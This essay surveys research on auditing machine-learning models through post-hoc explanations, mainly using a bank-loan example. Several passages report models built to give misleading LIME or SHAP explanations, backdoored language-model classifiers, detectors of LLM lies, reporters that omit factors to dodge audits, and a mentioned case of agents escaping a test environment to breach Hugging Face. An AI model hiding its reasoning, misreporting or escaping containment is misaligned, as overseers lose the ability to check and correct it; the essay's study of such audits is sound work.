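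Take an input on the outer sphere. If the ball is large, the spheres curve inside it, and no flat cut can separate the middle sphere from the other two. If the ball is small enough for the spheres to look almost flat, a cut can work, but the ball contains hardly any data. The theorem is that every such explanation either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most

3^(1−d)

of the data, where d is the number of dimensions.

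With 10 dimensions, this limit is 1/3⁹, or about 1 in 20,000. An auditor would need around two million files to expect 100 in the region. With 30 dimensions, the limit is 1/3²⁹, or about 1 in 69 trillion. If all eight billion people on Earth applied for a loan, the chance that at least one fell inside the region would be at most about 1 in 9,000.

Real loan data are unlikely to look like this, because thirty facts about an applicant are usually correlated and a simple rule may cover many people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. They expect each explanation to cover a much smaller region for images, because a saliency map fits one photograph so closely that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on any other. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

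### Detecting misleading explanations

An auditor who can send the model her own inputs has more evidence. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents an early detector for this situation. It records the model's decisions on cases the auditor has collected, compares the model's decisions on further inputs with those on the most similar collected cases, and computes a score that rises when the decisions are inconsistent.

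On three datasets, about credit, reoffending and crime rates, the detector flagged every manipulated model and no others if the threshold was in the right range. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but the range for LIME was only 0.11 to 0.12, because one unmanipulated model scored 0.11 and two manipulated ones scored 0.12. The researchers knew which models had been manipulated when they reported these ranges. An auditor choosing a threshold beforehand could easily have missed the range for LIME. The detector was also tailored to one known kind of manipulation.

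Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested whether explanations can be used to tell apart the models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict equally well but may reach their predictions in different ways. They used ten manipulated models that based their decisions on race or gender but whose LIME or SHAP explanations pointed to an irrelevant feature. For each model, they wrote several competing explanations and checked which one scored highest.

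Two older metrics change the features an explanation ranks as important or unimportant and measure how much the model's output changes. One failed to give the correct explanation the best score in three of the ten cases, and the other failed in seven. The researchers' own metric, AXE, uses only existing data and decisions. It finds the recorded cases most similar in the feature the explanation ranks highest, and checks whether their decisions predict the decision in question. AXE gave the correct explanation the highest score in all ten cases.

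This is a good result for a method that needs so little access, but the test was easy in that each model used a single protected feature, which a table of decisions by race or gender would have exposed without any explanation. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the decisions, not whether the model uses it. If almost everyone in a district used the same bank branch, an explanation that named the branch would score nearly as well as one that named the district.

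Written explanations can also reveal manipulation. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studied language models that classify documents and explain their answers. Checking whether the document supported the explanation gave a strong warning of tampering, unless the tampering was designed to evade the check. In that case, a further check of the evidence recovered only part of the signal. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates". Popoola and Sheppard likewise argue that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model applies the same criteria to different groups. An auditor can still treat a suspicious explanation as a reason to investigate.

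### Choosing which features to check

An auditor with a limited budget might test only the features that the bank reports as important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, showed that this rewards leaving factors out of the report. In their setting, someone reports the importance of each factor as a number from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces some of the factors several times, measures how often the decision changes, and imposes a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported number and the frequency she measured.

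Suppose that replacing an applicant's district changes the decision half the time, and the auditor makes three replacements. She can only observe a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the bank receives an average penalty of about 0.08 even if it truthfully reports 0.5. If it reports 0 and she then never tests district, it receives no penalty. If she tests district regardless, the average penalty for reporting 0 is about 0.33, so the bank does better by telling the truth.

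Zhang and colleagues simulated a reporter that always minimised its expected penalty. It reported zero importance for 37 per cent of the factors when tests were allocated in proportion to reported importance, but reported every factor truthfully when the tests did not depend on its report. Reserving 10 per cent of the testing budget for checks that did not depend on the report was enough to bring truthful reporting to about 98 per cent.

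Real language models responded in the same way when the researchers listed the payoff of each possible report, but much less when they had to work out the incentive themselves. Banks may be better at working it out. A regulator can protect herself with little effort by testing district in some files, whether or not the bank mentions it.

### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may still mislead her |
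|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and explanations | compare groups; test rules that cover many people | a rule that covers nobody else in her files |
| Free querying | change one feature and see whether the decision changes | answers from a model the bank does not use for customers |
| Weights, code and training data | rerun the explainer; inspect the model's internal activity; retrain | a choice among several defensible explanations |

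How much each kind of access helps depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on small models with five input features. In one task, a detector judged whether a reported answer was the model's actual answer to a given input. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a false answer as more suspicious than a true one. When the detector saw only the model's decisions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries the detector used. On average, access to the raw score behind the decision raised AUROC by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

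The results differed when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a large enough detector, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank accepts fewer people from one district mainly needs to see more of its decisions, but she needs to see inside the model if she suspects that the bank is misreporting them.

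Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model and test its decisions directly does not need the bank's explanations. Attributions might still suggest which feature to test, but the bank has no reason to supply one that points to a problem, and the examiner can compute her own with LIME or KernelSHAP.

Part of this work can be automated. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access carried out a routine audit of clinical prediction networks from start to finish, without seeing their weights. A few lines of code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The language model also reported noise in the networks as faithfully as it reported the patterns the researchers had planted, so a person still had to decide which findings mattered.

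Cryptography can let a customer check that the bank uses one model throughout without seeing the weights. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) have the bank commit to a fixed set of weights and supply, with each decision, a mathematical proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. The bank and the customer both contribute to the random numbers used for sampling, so the bank cannot pick a convenient sample. With 300 LIME samples and networks with two layers of 16 units, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

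The proof prevents the bank from swapping models or changing LIME's settings between customers. The bank can still choose favourable settings at the start, unless the regulator sets them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no protection if the bank trained the model to produce innocuous explanations.

With full access, an auditor can read the code, recompute the attributions and retrain the model, but this doesn't show which baseline the bank should have used. Inspecting a model's internals has limits too. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by large language models from the models' internal activity. With full access and the most data, the detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

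Outside investigators often get much less access than this. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

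## What explanations of single decisions reveal about the rest of the model

Suppose a regulator has recomputed a bank's explanation of a decision, found it stable and confirmed that it is correct for that applicant. She also wants to know how the model treats other applicants, but the explanation covers only one decision.

### What one explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models that the bank might be using less complex. The regulator starts with the models that fit what she already knows, for instance that the model is a decision tree. She uses the applicant's score to rule out every tree that would have given the applicant a different score. She then uses the explanation to rule out every remaining tree that would have produced a different explanation.

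Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is high if a set of models can match random labels. Draw n applicants at random and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model g in the set whose scores agree best with the tosses σ, and average the result over many repetitions:

R = E[ max over g of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · g(xᵢ) ]

If scores run from −1 to 1 and every possible pattern of tosses is matched by some model in the set, R is 1. The regulator then cannot rule out any treatment of those n applicants. If only one model is left, R is 0, because the tosses match its scores as often as they oppose them.

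For example, suppose she knows that the score is a straight line in one feature, with a slope between −1 and 1, and that the applicant at x₀ scores 0. Another applicant, at x, could score anything from −|x − x₀| to |x − x₀|. Whichever way the coin lands, a line with slope 1 or −1 matches it with a score of size |x − x₀|, so with n = 1 the complexity is the average distance between x and x₀. A gradient explanation gives her the slope, which leaves only one possible line and reduces the complexity to 0.

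An explanation can be faithful without ruling out any possible model. "We refused you because your score was below 0.70" is true, but a regulator who already knows the score and the threshold learns nothing from it. Other explanations rule out too few models to matter. A decision tree's score changes in steps, so its gradient is 0 for almost every applicant. A gradient of 0 rules out only the trees that have a step exactly at the applicant's input values, and the set of remaining trees is as complex as before.

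### Straight lines and wiggly lines

A gradient identifies a straight line completely, but a very small departure from straightness is enough to make it useless. Günther and colleagues consider all smooth functions that stay within a small distance ε of some straight line. One of them is:

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(3000x)

This score never differs from x by more than 0.001, so the bank could use x itself as the score and hardly anyone's decision would change. But the gradient is 1 + 3·cos(3000x), which swings between −2 and 4 each time x grows by about 0.002. An applicant whose gradient is −2 would seem better off with a lower x, although the score rises with x over any distance that matters.

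Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for this set, however small ε is. The model that best matches the coin tosses can be changed only in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained applicant to give it the gradient the regulator saw. If the neighbourhood is small enough, it contains none of the n other applicants, so the changed model matches the tosses just as well. The same argument applies to the set of all differentiable functions, and a similar one applies to the set of all polynomials.

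Gradients become informative again if the slope is limited in both steepness and how fast it can change. Limiting only the steepness is not enough, because the slope could still flip from one applicant to the next. Suppose the gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs. The score at a distance r from the applicant can then differ from the straight-line prediction by at most βr²/2. With β = 2, this limit is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, but 1 at a distance of 1. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for every finite β, but leave open which values are small enough for an explanation to be useful in practice.

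### SHAP and decision trees

For decision trees of unlimited depth, a SHAP explanation is also uninformative, even though SHAP averages over the whole population and so depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the population's average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. If the features are continuous, such as income to the cent, a randomly drawn applicant almost certainly shares none of her values. A deep tree can put each drawn applicant in a tiny leaf of its own, with any score, while its other leaves produce the SHAP values that the regulator saw.

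The result also holds for additive models whose components are deep trees. SHAP recovers such models only one point at a time, and a curve with unlimited steps can take any values between the points the regulator knows.

Shallow trees are different because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has no more than eight. SHAP values add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, so together with the score they determine the average. If a shallow tree needs all its leaves to match the coin tosses, it has none left for adjusting its average, so the explanation rules out some patterns of scores. Günther and colleagues show that the explanation is informative if n is large enough, but not how much a regulator would learn from it.

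### Explanations that cover a region

An explanation can also be informative about other decisions if it comes with a guarantee about a whole region of inputs. If the rule "We refuse people who earn less than €25,000 and owe more than €10,000" has no exceptions, it determines the decision for everyone it covers, however complex the model is. A counterfactual explanation does something similar if it gives the smallest change of any kind that would reverse the decision, because everyone closer to the applicant than that must get the same decision as the applicant. The software in common use looks for a nearby change but rarely guarantees that it is the smallest. A gradient is informative for any differentiable model of limited steepness if the bank also guarantees a limit on how much the gradient varies within a stated radius.

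To establish these guarantees, someone has to examine the model throughout the region. A bank that can do this knows much more than why it refused one applicant.

Günther and colleagues also prove that a rule with exceptions is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even if it is right for 99 per cent of the people it covers. Their definition is this strict because Rademacher complexity allows a different model for each sample of applicants, so there is always a tree whose few exceptions fall on the people drawn. The bank's model doesn't change in response to the regulator's sample, so if she randomly draws another applicant covered by the rule, she can predict the decision with 99 per cent confidence. That is useful evidence, although it doesn't rule out any decision for a particular person.

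They find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are appropriate for auditing or high-risk uses unless the developer shows that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. Their theorems support this conclusion when a regulator wants a guarantee about how the model treats other applicants, but give less reason to dismiss explanations as evidence of what the model usually does.

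### Reconstructing a model from many gradients

The negative results hold for any number of explanations. For example, if the model could be any differentiable function, a regulator learns no more about the rest of the model from a thousand gradients than from one, because the function can be adjusted near each of the thousand applicants to match the gradient there without changing it elsewhere. For simpler sets of models, the number of explanations matters a great deal.

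Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that gradients can reveal an entire network with one hidden layer. In their networks, each hidden unit is either off or passes on a weighted sum of the inputs. Within any region where the same units are on, the score is linear, so the gradient is constant. Their algorithm uses binary search along a random line through the input space to find where the gradient changes. At each change, one unit switches on or off, and the difference between the gradients on either side is that unit's weights, up to their sign. After finding every unit, the algorithm works out the signs from a few more scores.

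With h hidden units, this method takes on the order of h·log h queries if the units' weights are linearly independent. For 100 hidden units and 1,000 input features, that is a few hundred gradients, ignoring constants, while an investigator who sees only scores would need on the order of 100,000 queries. A simpler procedure, which fits a new network to the observed gradients, works on other kinds of network. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, this procedure reached 95 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

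Milli and colleagues present this as a danger to companies that want to keep their models secret, but a regulator would welcome it. It is the clearest case of explanations of single decisions revealing the model as a whole. The theorem requires exact gradients at inputs that the investigator chooses, and a network known to have a particular form. The experiments rely on weaker assumptions but also show less, because a copy that classifies 95 per cent of ordinary digits correctly may still lack a rule that the original applies only to unusual ones.

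### Testing a generalization

Most people who use explanations read a few and form an impression of what the model generally does, rather than reconstructing it. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) introduced a way to test such impressions. The user writes a rule that gives a range of attribution values for a certain kind of feature, and the software checks the rule against many explanations.

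Their main example is a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model gives strongly positive words a large weight and ignores words like "for". Zhou and colleagues turned the claim about positive words into a rule that every word more positive than "memorable" has a SHAP value between 0.48 and 1. They scored it in three ways:

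- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. It was 1.6 per cent.
- Validity is the share of those words whose SHAP value falls within the range. It was 3.1 per cent.
- Sharpness is the chance that the value of a word picked at random from the whole dataset falls outside the range. It was 99.8 per cent.

The rule was precise but almost always wrong. Making it right about 90 per cent of the time required widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which reduced its sharpness to 28.6 per cent. More than 70 per cent of all words fall in that range, so the rule no longer distinguishes positive words from others very well. The claim about words like "for" did better, but with a range of −0.05 to 0.05 it was still right only 64 per cent of the time.

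The rule behind the 3.1 per cent figure is a little strict, because it requires other words to score at least as high as the one example. The direction of the effect carried over to other reviews much better than its size. Zhou and colleagues found that about nine in ten strongly positive words had a SHAP value above 0.01, so a reader who concluded only that such words tend to raise the score would have been mostly right.

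Reading more explanations helped less than one might expect. The researchers derived rules from 1, 10 or 30 reviews, chosen either at random or with Ribeiro and colleagues' algorithm for picking representative cases. With 10 reviews, only one rule had a validity above 80 per cent. It came from random reviews and concerned common words such as "the". The representative reviews contained more varied words, but rules based on them were generally less valid because common words were underrepresented.

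Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules with the help of 300 reviews. Together the rules covered every word, and the ranges they predicted were right 89.4 per cent of the time on new reviews, but ranges that wide would fit a random word about 74 per cent of the time. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that words like "the" tended to have positive values, apparently because SHAP removes words and the model rates ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

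These rules describe SHAP values, so even a perfectly valid rule does not by itself predict the model's output. But a supervisor can use the method to see how far to trust an impression before acting on it.

### From sampled cases to the same population

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, studied a related problem with explanations that are themselves small models. LIME can make as many perturbed copies of an applicant as it needs, but other explainers fit their local models to a fixed sample of real cases, so they may fit those cases well and new ones badly.

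To measure this, take a real applicant x and the explanations that the software produced for inputs near her. Use each explanation to predict her score, square the errors and average them, then average over all applicants. Li and colleagues proved a bound on this error for new applicants. With high probability, it is at most

error on the m sampled cases + C · ρ · R · ln m

Here C is a constant, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the local models, which for linear models typically shrinks as 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if every explanation uses the same neighbourhood and √m if no two neighbourhoods overlap.

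In a simple setting that they work out, each neighbourhood covers the same share s of the population, and ρ is 1/√s. The last term is then proportional to 1/√(s·m), leaving out the logarithm, and s·m is the number of sampled cases in a typical neighbourhood. Suppose the bank has 10,000 cases. If each neighbourhood covers 1 per cent of applicants, it contains about 100 cases, and the term is about 0.1 before constants. If it covers one applicant in 10,000, the term is about 1, and the bound guarantees nothing useful. (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that auditors face much the same problem with explanations that cover few people.)

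Wide neighbourhoods also have a drawback, because a straight line fits a large region worse than a small one. In experiments on standard regression datasets, Li and colleagues found widths that kept both problems small, and the gap in fit between sampled and new cases usually narrowed as neighbourhoods grew. For images, they expect practical neighbourhoods to overlap so little that the bound becomes trivial.

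For tables with few features, local explanations that fit a large sample can be shown to fit new cases too. This answers the objection that they never generalize, but the guarantee covers only the average error and assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the sample.

### What averages add and hide

The usual way to combine many SHAP explanations is to take the absolute value of a feature's attribution for each person and average over the population:

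importance of feature i = E[ |φᵢ(x)| ]

Averaging explanations can reveal faults that no single explanation shows. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models on census data. For some models, they first replaced the ages of 10 per cent of high earners with the average age of 38. They then used a separate classifier to detect from a model's SHAP explanations whether its training data contained this error. The classifier's accuracy was 63.2 per cent with one explanation, 84 per cent with 10, 99.8 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 1,000. With 1,000 LIME explanations, it was only 75.9 per cent.

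This is good evidence that a collection of explanations can contain information about the whole model. The classifier had learned from labelled examples what this particular error looks like, an advantage that a supervisor usually lacks. People who saw plots of 1,000 SHAP explanations were right 67.4 per cent of the time.

Averages can also hide a feature completely. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model that clearly depends on a feature whose interventional SHAP value is exactly 0 for every case in the data. Their data lie on a ring, but four kinds of applicant are enough to show the effect. Suppose each kind makes up a quarter of the population:

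| Applicant | Score | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, not retired | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 to 65, not retired | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 30 to 65, retired | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Over 65, retired | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The people in the top two rows are both still working, so only their age can explain why one scores 1 and the other 0. Yet interventional SHAP attributes none of this difference to age, and age's average importance is 0. This is because the method also runs the model on retired people under 30 and working people over 65. Neither group occurs in the data, and this model happens to give both a score of −3, which exactly cancels the effect of age.

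As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data include the missing combinations, and the average importance of age rises from 0 to 0.75. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 for every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations. They also prove that if a feature's average importance over the shuffled data is small, discarding it changes predictions little on average. This also holds for KernelSHAP, even if it approximates the true SHAP values badly.

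Another remedy is to describe groups of cases separately. Britton (2019) points out that higher temperatures may increase bike rentals on average but make no difference on days with heavy rain. A curve of the average effect hides this, and an explanation of the prediction for one warm day doesn't show whether it applies to another. Britton's method, *VINE*, looks for clusters of cases in which a feature has a similar effect and briefly describes each one.

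Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set of features that largely determines the decision, instead of averaging attributions. To score a set, they draw an applicant at random, then draw another with the same values for those features, and measure how often the two get the same decision. Their algorithm queries the model on inputs it generates itself and finds, with high probability, a set whose score is within a chosen margin of the best possible. They warn that explanations based on a sparse sample of recorded cases can miss complex interactions between features. Their guarantee assumes that the features are independent and that every possible value has a nonzero probability.

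### A condition that applies to one applicant in 1,000

In the bank's formula x₁ + x₂·x₃, the district (x₂) matters only for applicants who used a broker (x₃). Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment (x₁), half live in the district, 1 in 1,000 used a broker, and these three facts are independent.

For Bea, who applied directly, the missed payment gets an interventional SHAP value of 0.5, which is 1 minus the average of 0.5. District's contribution depends on whether SHAP adds it before or after broker. If SHAP adds district after broker, it contributes nothing, because the calculation already includes her direct application. If SHAP adds it before, it raises the expected score by 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005. Each case covers half of the orders, so district gets 0.00025, which a supervisor would reasonably take for zero.

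The table shows how district's values depend on the share of broker applications, although the formula never changes:

| Share who use a broker | District's SHAP value for Bea | District's average importance | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing a broker application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | about 3,000 |
| none | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

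The chance that n random cases include no broker application is 0.999ⁿ. For 100 cases this is about 90 per cent, so a supervisor who reads 100 explanations will probably not see a broker application. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a condition at least once, the supervisor would need to read about 3/f explanations, where f is the condition's frequency. If the condition affects one applicant in a million, that is three million explanations.

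If she does come across a broker application, its explanation is clear. Ana, who used a broker, gets about 0.25 for district, a thousand times Bea's value. An algorithm that picks varied cases could show her Ana's explanation, but only if Ana is among the cases it can choose from.

Methods that summarize many explanations would not reveal the problem either. A rule in the style of Zhou and colleagues, that district's SHAP value lies between −0.01 and 0.01, is valid for 99.9 per cent of applicants. If the bank explained every score by the missed payment alone, as g = x₁, the average squared error would be 0.0005. If it refuses everyone with a score of 1 or more, the missed payment alone reaches 99.95 per cent on Koriche and Bounia's measure, so an algorithm with a margin of 1 per cent could leave district out. Shuffling the columns changes nothing, because the features are already independent.

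Each of these results is correct, and the bank can predict almost every score without knowing the district. But the model does use district against one applicant in 2,000, so it would be wrong to conclude from these results that it never does.

### From the population to new conditions

More data can solve the problem if broker applications are rare, and the supervisor can calculate in advance how much is needed, but it cannot help if broker applications have never occurred. If the bank has always dealt with its customers directly, x₃ is 0 in every record, and the models x₁ and x₁ + x₂·x₃ give identical scores for each recorded applicant. The models also have the same SHAP values, because SHAP takes its substitute values from the records, so even ten million explanations would not distinguish them. Shuffling the x₃ column does not help either, because every value in it is 0.

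The gradient is a partial exception because it does not depend on the records. For Bea, the derivative with respect to the broker input is 1, so the gradient does show that this input matters. But the bank's formula could just as well contain a threshold:

x₁ + x₂ · max(0, 2x₃ − 1)

This gives every applicant with yes-or-no inputs the same score as before. But at x₃ = 0, the derivative with respect to the broker input is 0, so the gradient no longer shows any sign of the condition.

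The bound of Li and colleagues does not apply here either, because it covers only new applicants from the old population. Suppose the bank signs a contract with a network of brokers, who soon bring in one applicant in five. Half of those applicants live in the district, so the district now raises the score of one applicant in ten. The model has not changed, and every explanation the supervisor collected is still correct for the person it concerned.

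## Why claims about dispositions need another kind of evidence

When the brokers arrived, the supervisor had a large file of correct explanations but no warning of how the model would treat the new applicants. Kästner and Crook argue that people should expect this from methods that explain decisions case by case. Their argument has three premises:

1. People cannot keep a system safe unless they can anticipate how it will respond to inputs it has not met before.
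2. To anticipate this, they need to know how the trained system is organized, meaning which parts do what and how the parts together produce its behaviour.
3. Methods such as LIME, applied to particular cases, do not usually supply this knowledge, even when someone collects the results of several methods.

Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires mechanistic interpretability, which treats a trained network much as biologists treat an organism. Researchers guess what a part of the network does, find the part, interfere with it and revise the guess. Kästner and Crook would still keep the older methods. They accept that LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and that refused applicants benefit from knowing what they could change.

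### The apple labelled "phone"

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label on an apple with the word "phone" written on the label, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness, and highlighting the label as the relevant part of the picture does not explain why CLIP relied on it.

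Suppose a saliency map for "phone" highlights the label. At least three accounts of the model would fit that map, and they lead to different predictions about other labels:

| What the model might do | Apple with a blank label | Apple labelled "piano" |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a written word like a picture of the thing it names | apple | piano |
| Take any white rectangle for a phone | phone | phone |
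| Recognise the shape of the word "phone" and no other word | apple | apple |

Researchers examined CLIP's internal activity and found neurons that respond to both pictures and text. This finding supports the account in the top row, and it made CLIP's response to other labels easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport weapon-detection system had a similar weakness.

The example supports the second premise less firmly than it seems to. Two more photographs, of an apple with a blank label and an apple labelled "piano", would also have distinguished the three accounts, without anyone looking inside the model. But knowing about the neurons gives a person a reason to try written words, which testing CLIP on ordinary pictures of fruit does not. A saliency map could have suggested the same test, but only to someone who already had a picture of a labelled apple.

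### Global and holistic explanations

Kästner and Crook want what they call holistic explanations, which describe a model's entire functional structure. They distinguish these from global explanations, which may give only a feature's average effect. An ideal global method could in principle produce a holistic explanation, but they think no existing method comes close.

A global statement about the bank's model might be that district has an average importance of 0.0005, while a holistic statement would be that the model multiplies district by broker and adds the result to the missed payment. Only the holistic statement lets the supervisor predict what will happen when one applicant in five comes through a broker.

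As an example from a real network, Kästner and Crook cite work on the image classifier InceptionV1 that Chris Olah and colleagues published in the online journal *Distill*. The researchers generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, and used these images to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families. One family seemed to detect curves. The researchers traced its connections back towards the input and found that earlier neurons detected short lines, which later neurons combined into curves.

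The researchers then tried to prove themselves wrong. The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. Finally, they set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of how the original worked, and it responded to images in much the same way. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but they could describe what it does in a few sentences.

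This is strong evidence about one component, because a wrong account would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently. It is far from a holistic explanation of InceptionV1, since curve detection is only a small part of recognising a thousand kinds of object. Kästner and Crook present it as proof that such work is possible, and admit that the work takes much more time and money than running LIME. They hope that software will automate some of it and that findings about one model will carry over to similar ones. They also argue that nobody needs to explain every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network.

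### Whether testing is enough

People often predict how something will behave without knowing how it works. If next year's applicants resemble this year's, the bank can estimate how often its model will wrongly refuse people next year by checking a random sample of this year's decisions, without examining the network itself.

Kästner and Crook reply that testing can rarely cover every possible input. If a model takes three yes-or-no facts about an applicant, one of which is district, there are four pairs of inputs that differ only in district, so four comparisons settle whether the model ever uses it. With 30 such facts there are about 537 million pairs, which a computer could still check. With 100 there are about 6 × 10²⁹, too many for any computer to check. Kästner and Crook therefore recommend studying the mechanism in addition to testing.

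This is a good reply for claims about every possible applicant, but it does not show that all useful predictions require knowledge of the mechanism. The word "usually" in their third premise also matters, because there are exceptions. The supervisor can use SHAP values to see how an additive model treats each feature, and Milli and colleagues proved that gradients can reveal an entire network with one hidden layer. In both cases, she must already know something about how the model is built.

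Mechanism and testing are also hard to separate, because the *Distill* researchers established what the curve detectors do by testing them. Knowing the mechanism gives people a reason to expect a test result to hold for inputs they have not tried. If the supervisor knows that the network uses district only where it multiplies it by broker, she can test that one operation instead of billions of applicants. But she has to be right that the network uses district nowhere else, which is again a claim about the whole network.

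Even with a complete account of the network, no one could predict everything that follows from using it. Kästner and Crook concede this for systems that work in particular social settings. For instance, the supervisor could not have learned from any description of the bank's model that the bank was about to sign a contract with brokers.

### Idealized explanations

Some critics go further and argue that methods like LIME produce rationalizations, which give people the false impression that they understand the network being explained. They argue this because a LIME explanation is a linear model of a nonlinear network, and the two sometimes give different answers.

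Philosophers of science point out that scientists learn a great deal from idealized models, which contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they did not interact, yet a student who learns it understands something true about why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. One model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes that the bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. Both assumptions are plainly false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

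On this view, LIME's inaccuracies serve similar purposes. A weighted sum is simple enough to read. A weight of zero shows that a feature makes no important difference near this input, even if its true effect is slightly above zero. Considering only small changes limits the explanation to those an applicant could realistically make.

The argument succeeds against the critics, because an explanation can be informative about a model's calculations without copying them. But it gives much less support to a claim about new inputs. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down, and they have tested it on many gases under many conditions. LIME tests its linear model on altered copies of one applicant and does not report how far from her it stays accurate. If Bea's explanation gives district a weight of zero, the supervisor cannot tell from it that district would matter for an otherwise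 identical applicant who used a broker.

The defence is about understanding why a system made a particular decision, so it is compatible with what Kästner and Crook say about unfamiliar cases.

### Models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further and argued that developers should use models that people can read, such as small decision trees, when the stakes are high. She objected that post-hoc methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing" (quoted in Kästner and Crook), and argued that for many tasks a readable model predicts about as well as an opaque one.

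A supervisor who reads the bank's formula, x₁ + x₂·x₃, can see that district matters for people who use a broker, even if no such person has ever applied. She doesn't need a sample of cases or an attribution to learn this.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey attempts to extend this idea to larger models. One older design adds up a curve for each feature and a surface for each chosen pair of features:

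F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The bank's formula is a model of this kind. Its surface for district and broker has only four points, three at 0 and one at 1, so the supervisor could find the rule by looking at them in a table.

Language models need designs that can handle text, such as concept bottleneck models. In these models, one part of the network estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as "has missed a payment", and another part computes the output from those concepts alone. The chosen concepts may omit information the task requires, so hybrid versions add a side channel that carries other information to the output. This improves accuracy but weakens the guarantee that the output depends only on the chosen concepts. For example, information about an applicant's district could affect the output through the side channel.

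Gao and colleagues report that newer designs can compete with ordinary models, although some results come from small language models and a narrow set of tasks. Rudin's advice is therefore easiest to follow for tables of data about loan applicants. A bank that wants a system to read case files and write reports has fewer readable models to choose from.

### Tracing a single prompt

Mechanistic work can also be local. Researchers often run a model on one prompt, switch off or replace an internal component, and record how the output changes. Gao and colleagues consider these experiments more faithful to the individual case than attributions, because the researchers intervene on the model itself. But the results are so detailed that they are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behavior.

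A more detailed explanation of one decision would not fully solve the problem, as the bank's model shows. If the model is a network in which one unit computes x₂·x₃, that unit outputs 0 for Bea, who applied directly, so switching it off changes nothing. A trace of her decision would therefore omit both the unit and district. For Ana, who used a broker, switching the unit off lowers the score from 2 to 1. Both applicants' traces would be exact, but a supervisor who saw only Bea's would learn no more about how the model treats broker applicants than she would from Bea's SHAP values.

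The *Distill* researchers avoided this problem by studying what a component does across many inputs, including artificial ones. Their evidence was better both because they tried a range of conditions and because they looked inside the network. Sparse autoencoders, one tool for looking inside, reproduce a network's activity only approximately, so their list of features may omit part of what the network computes.

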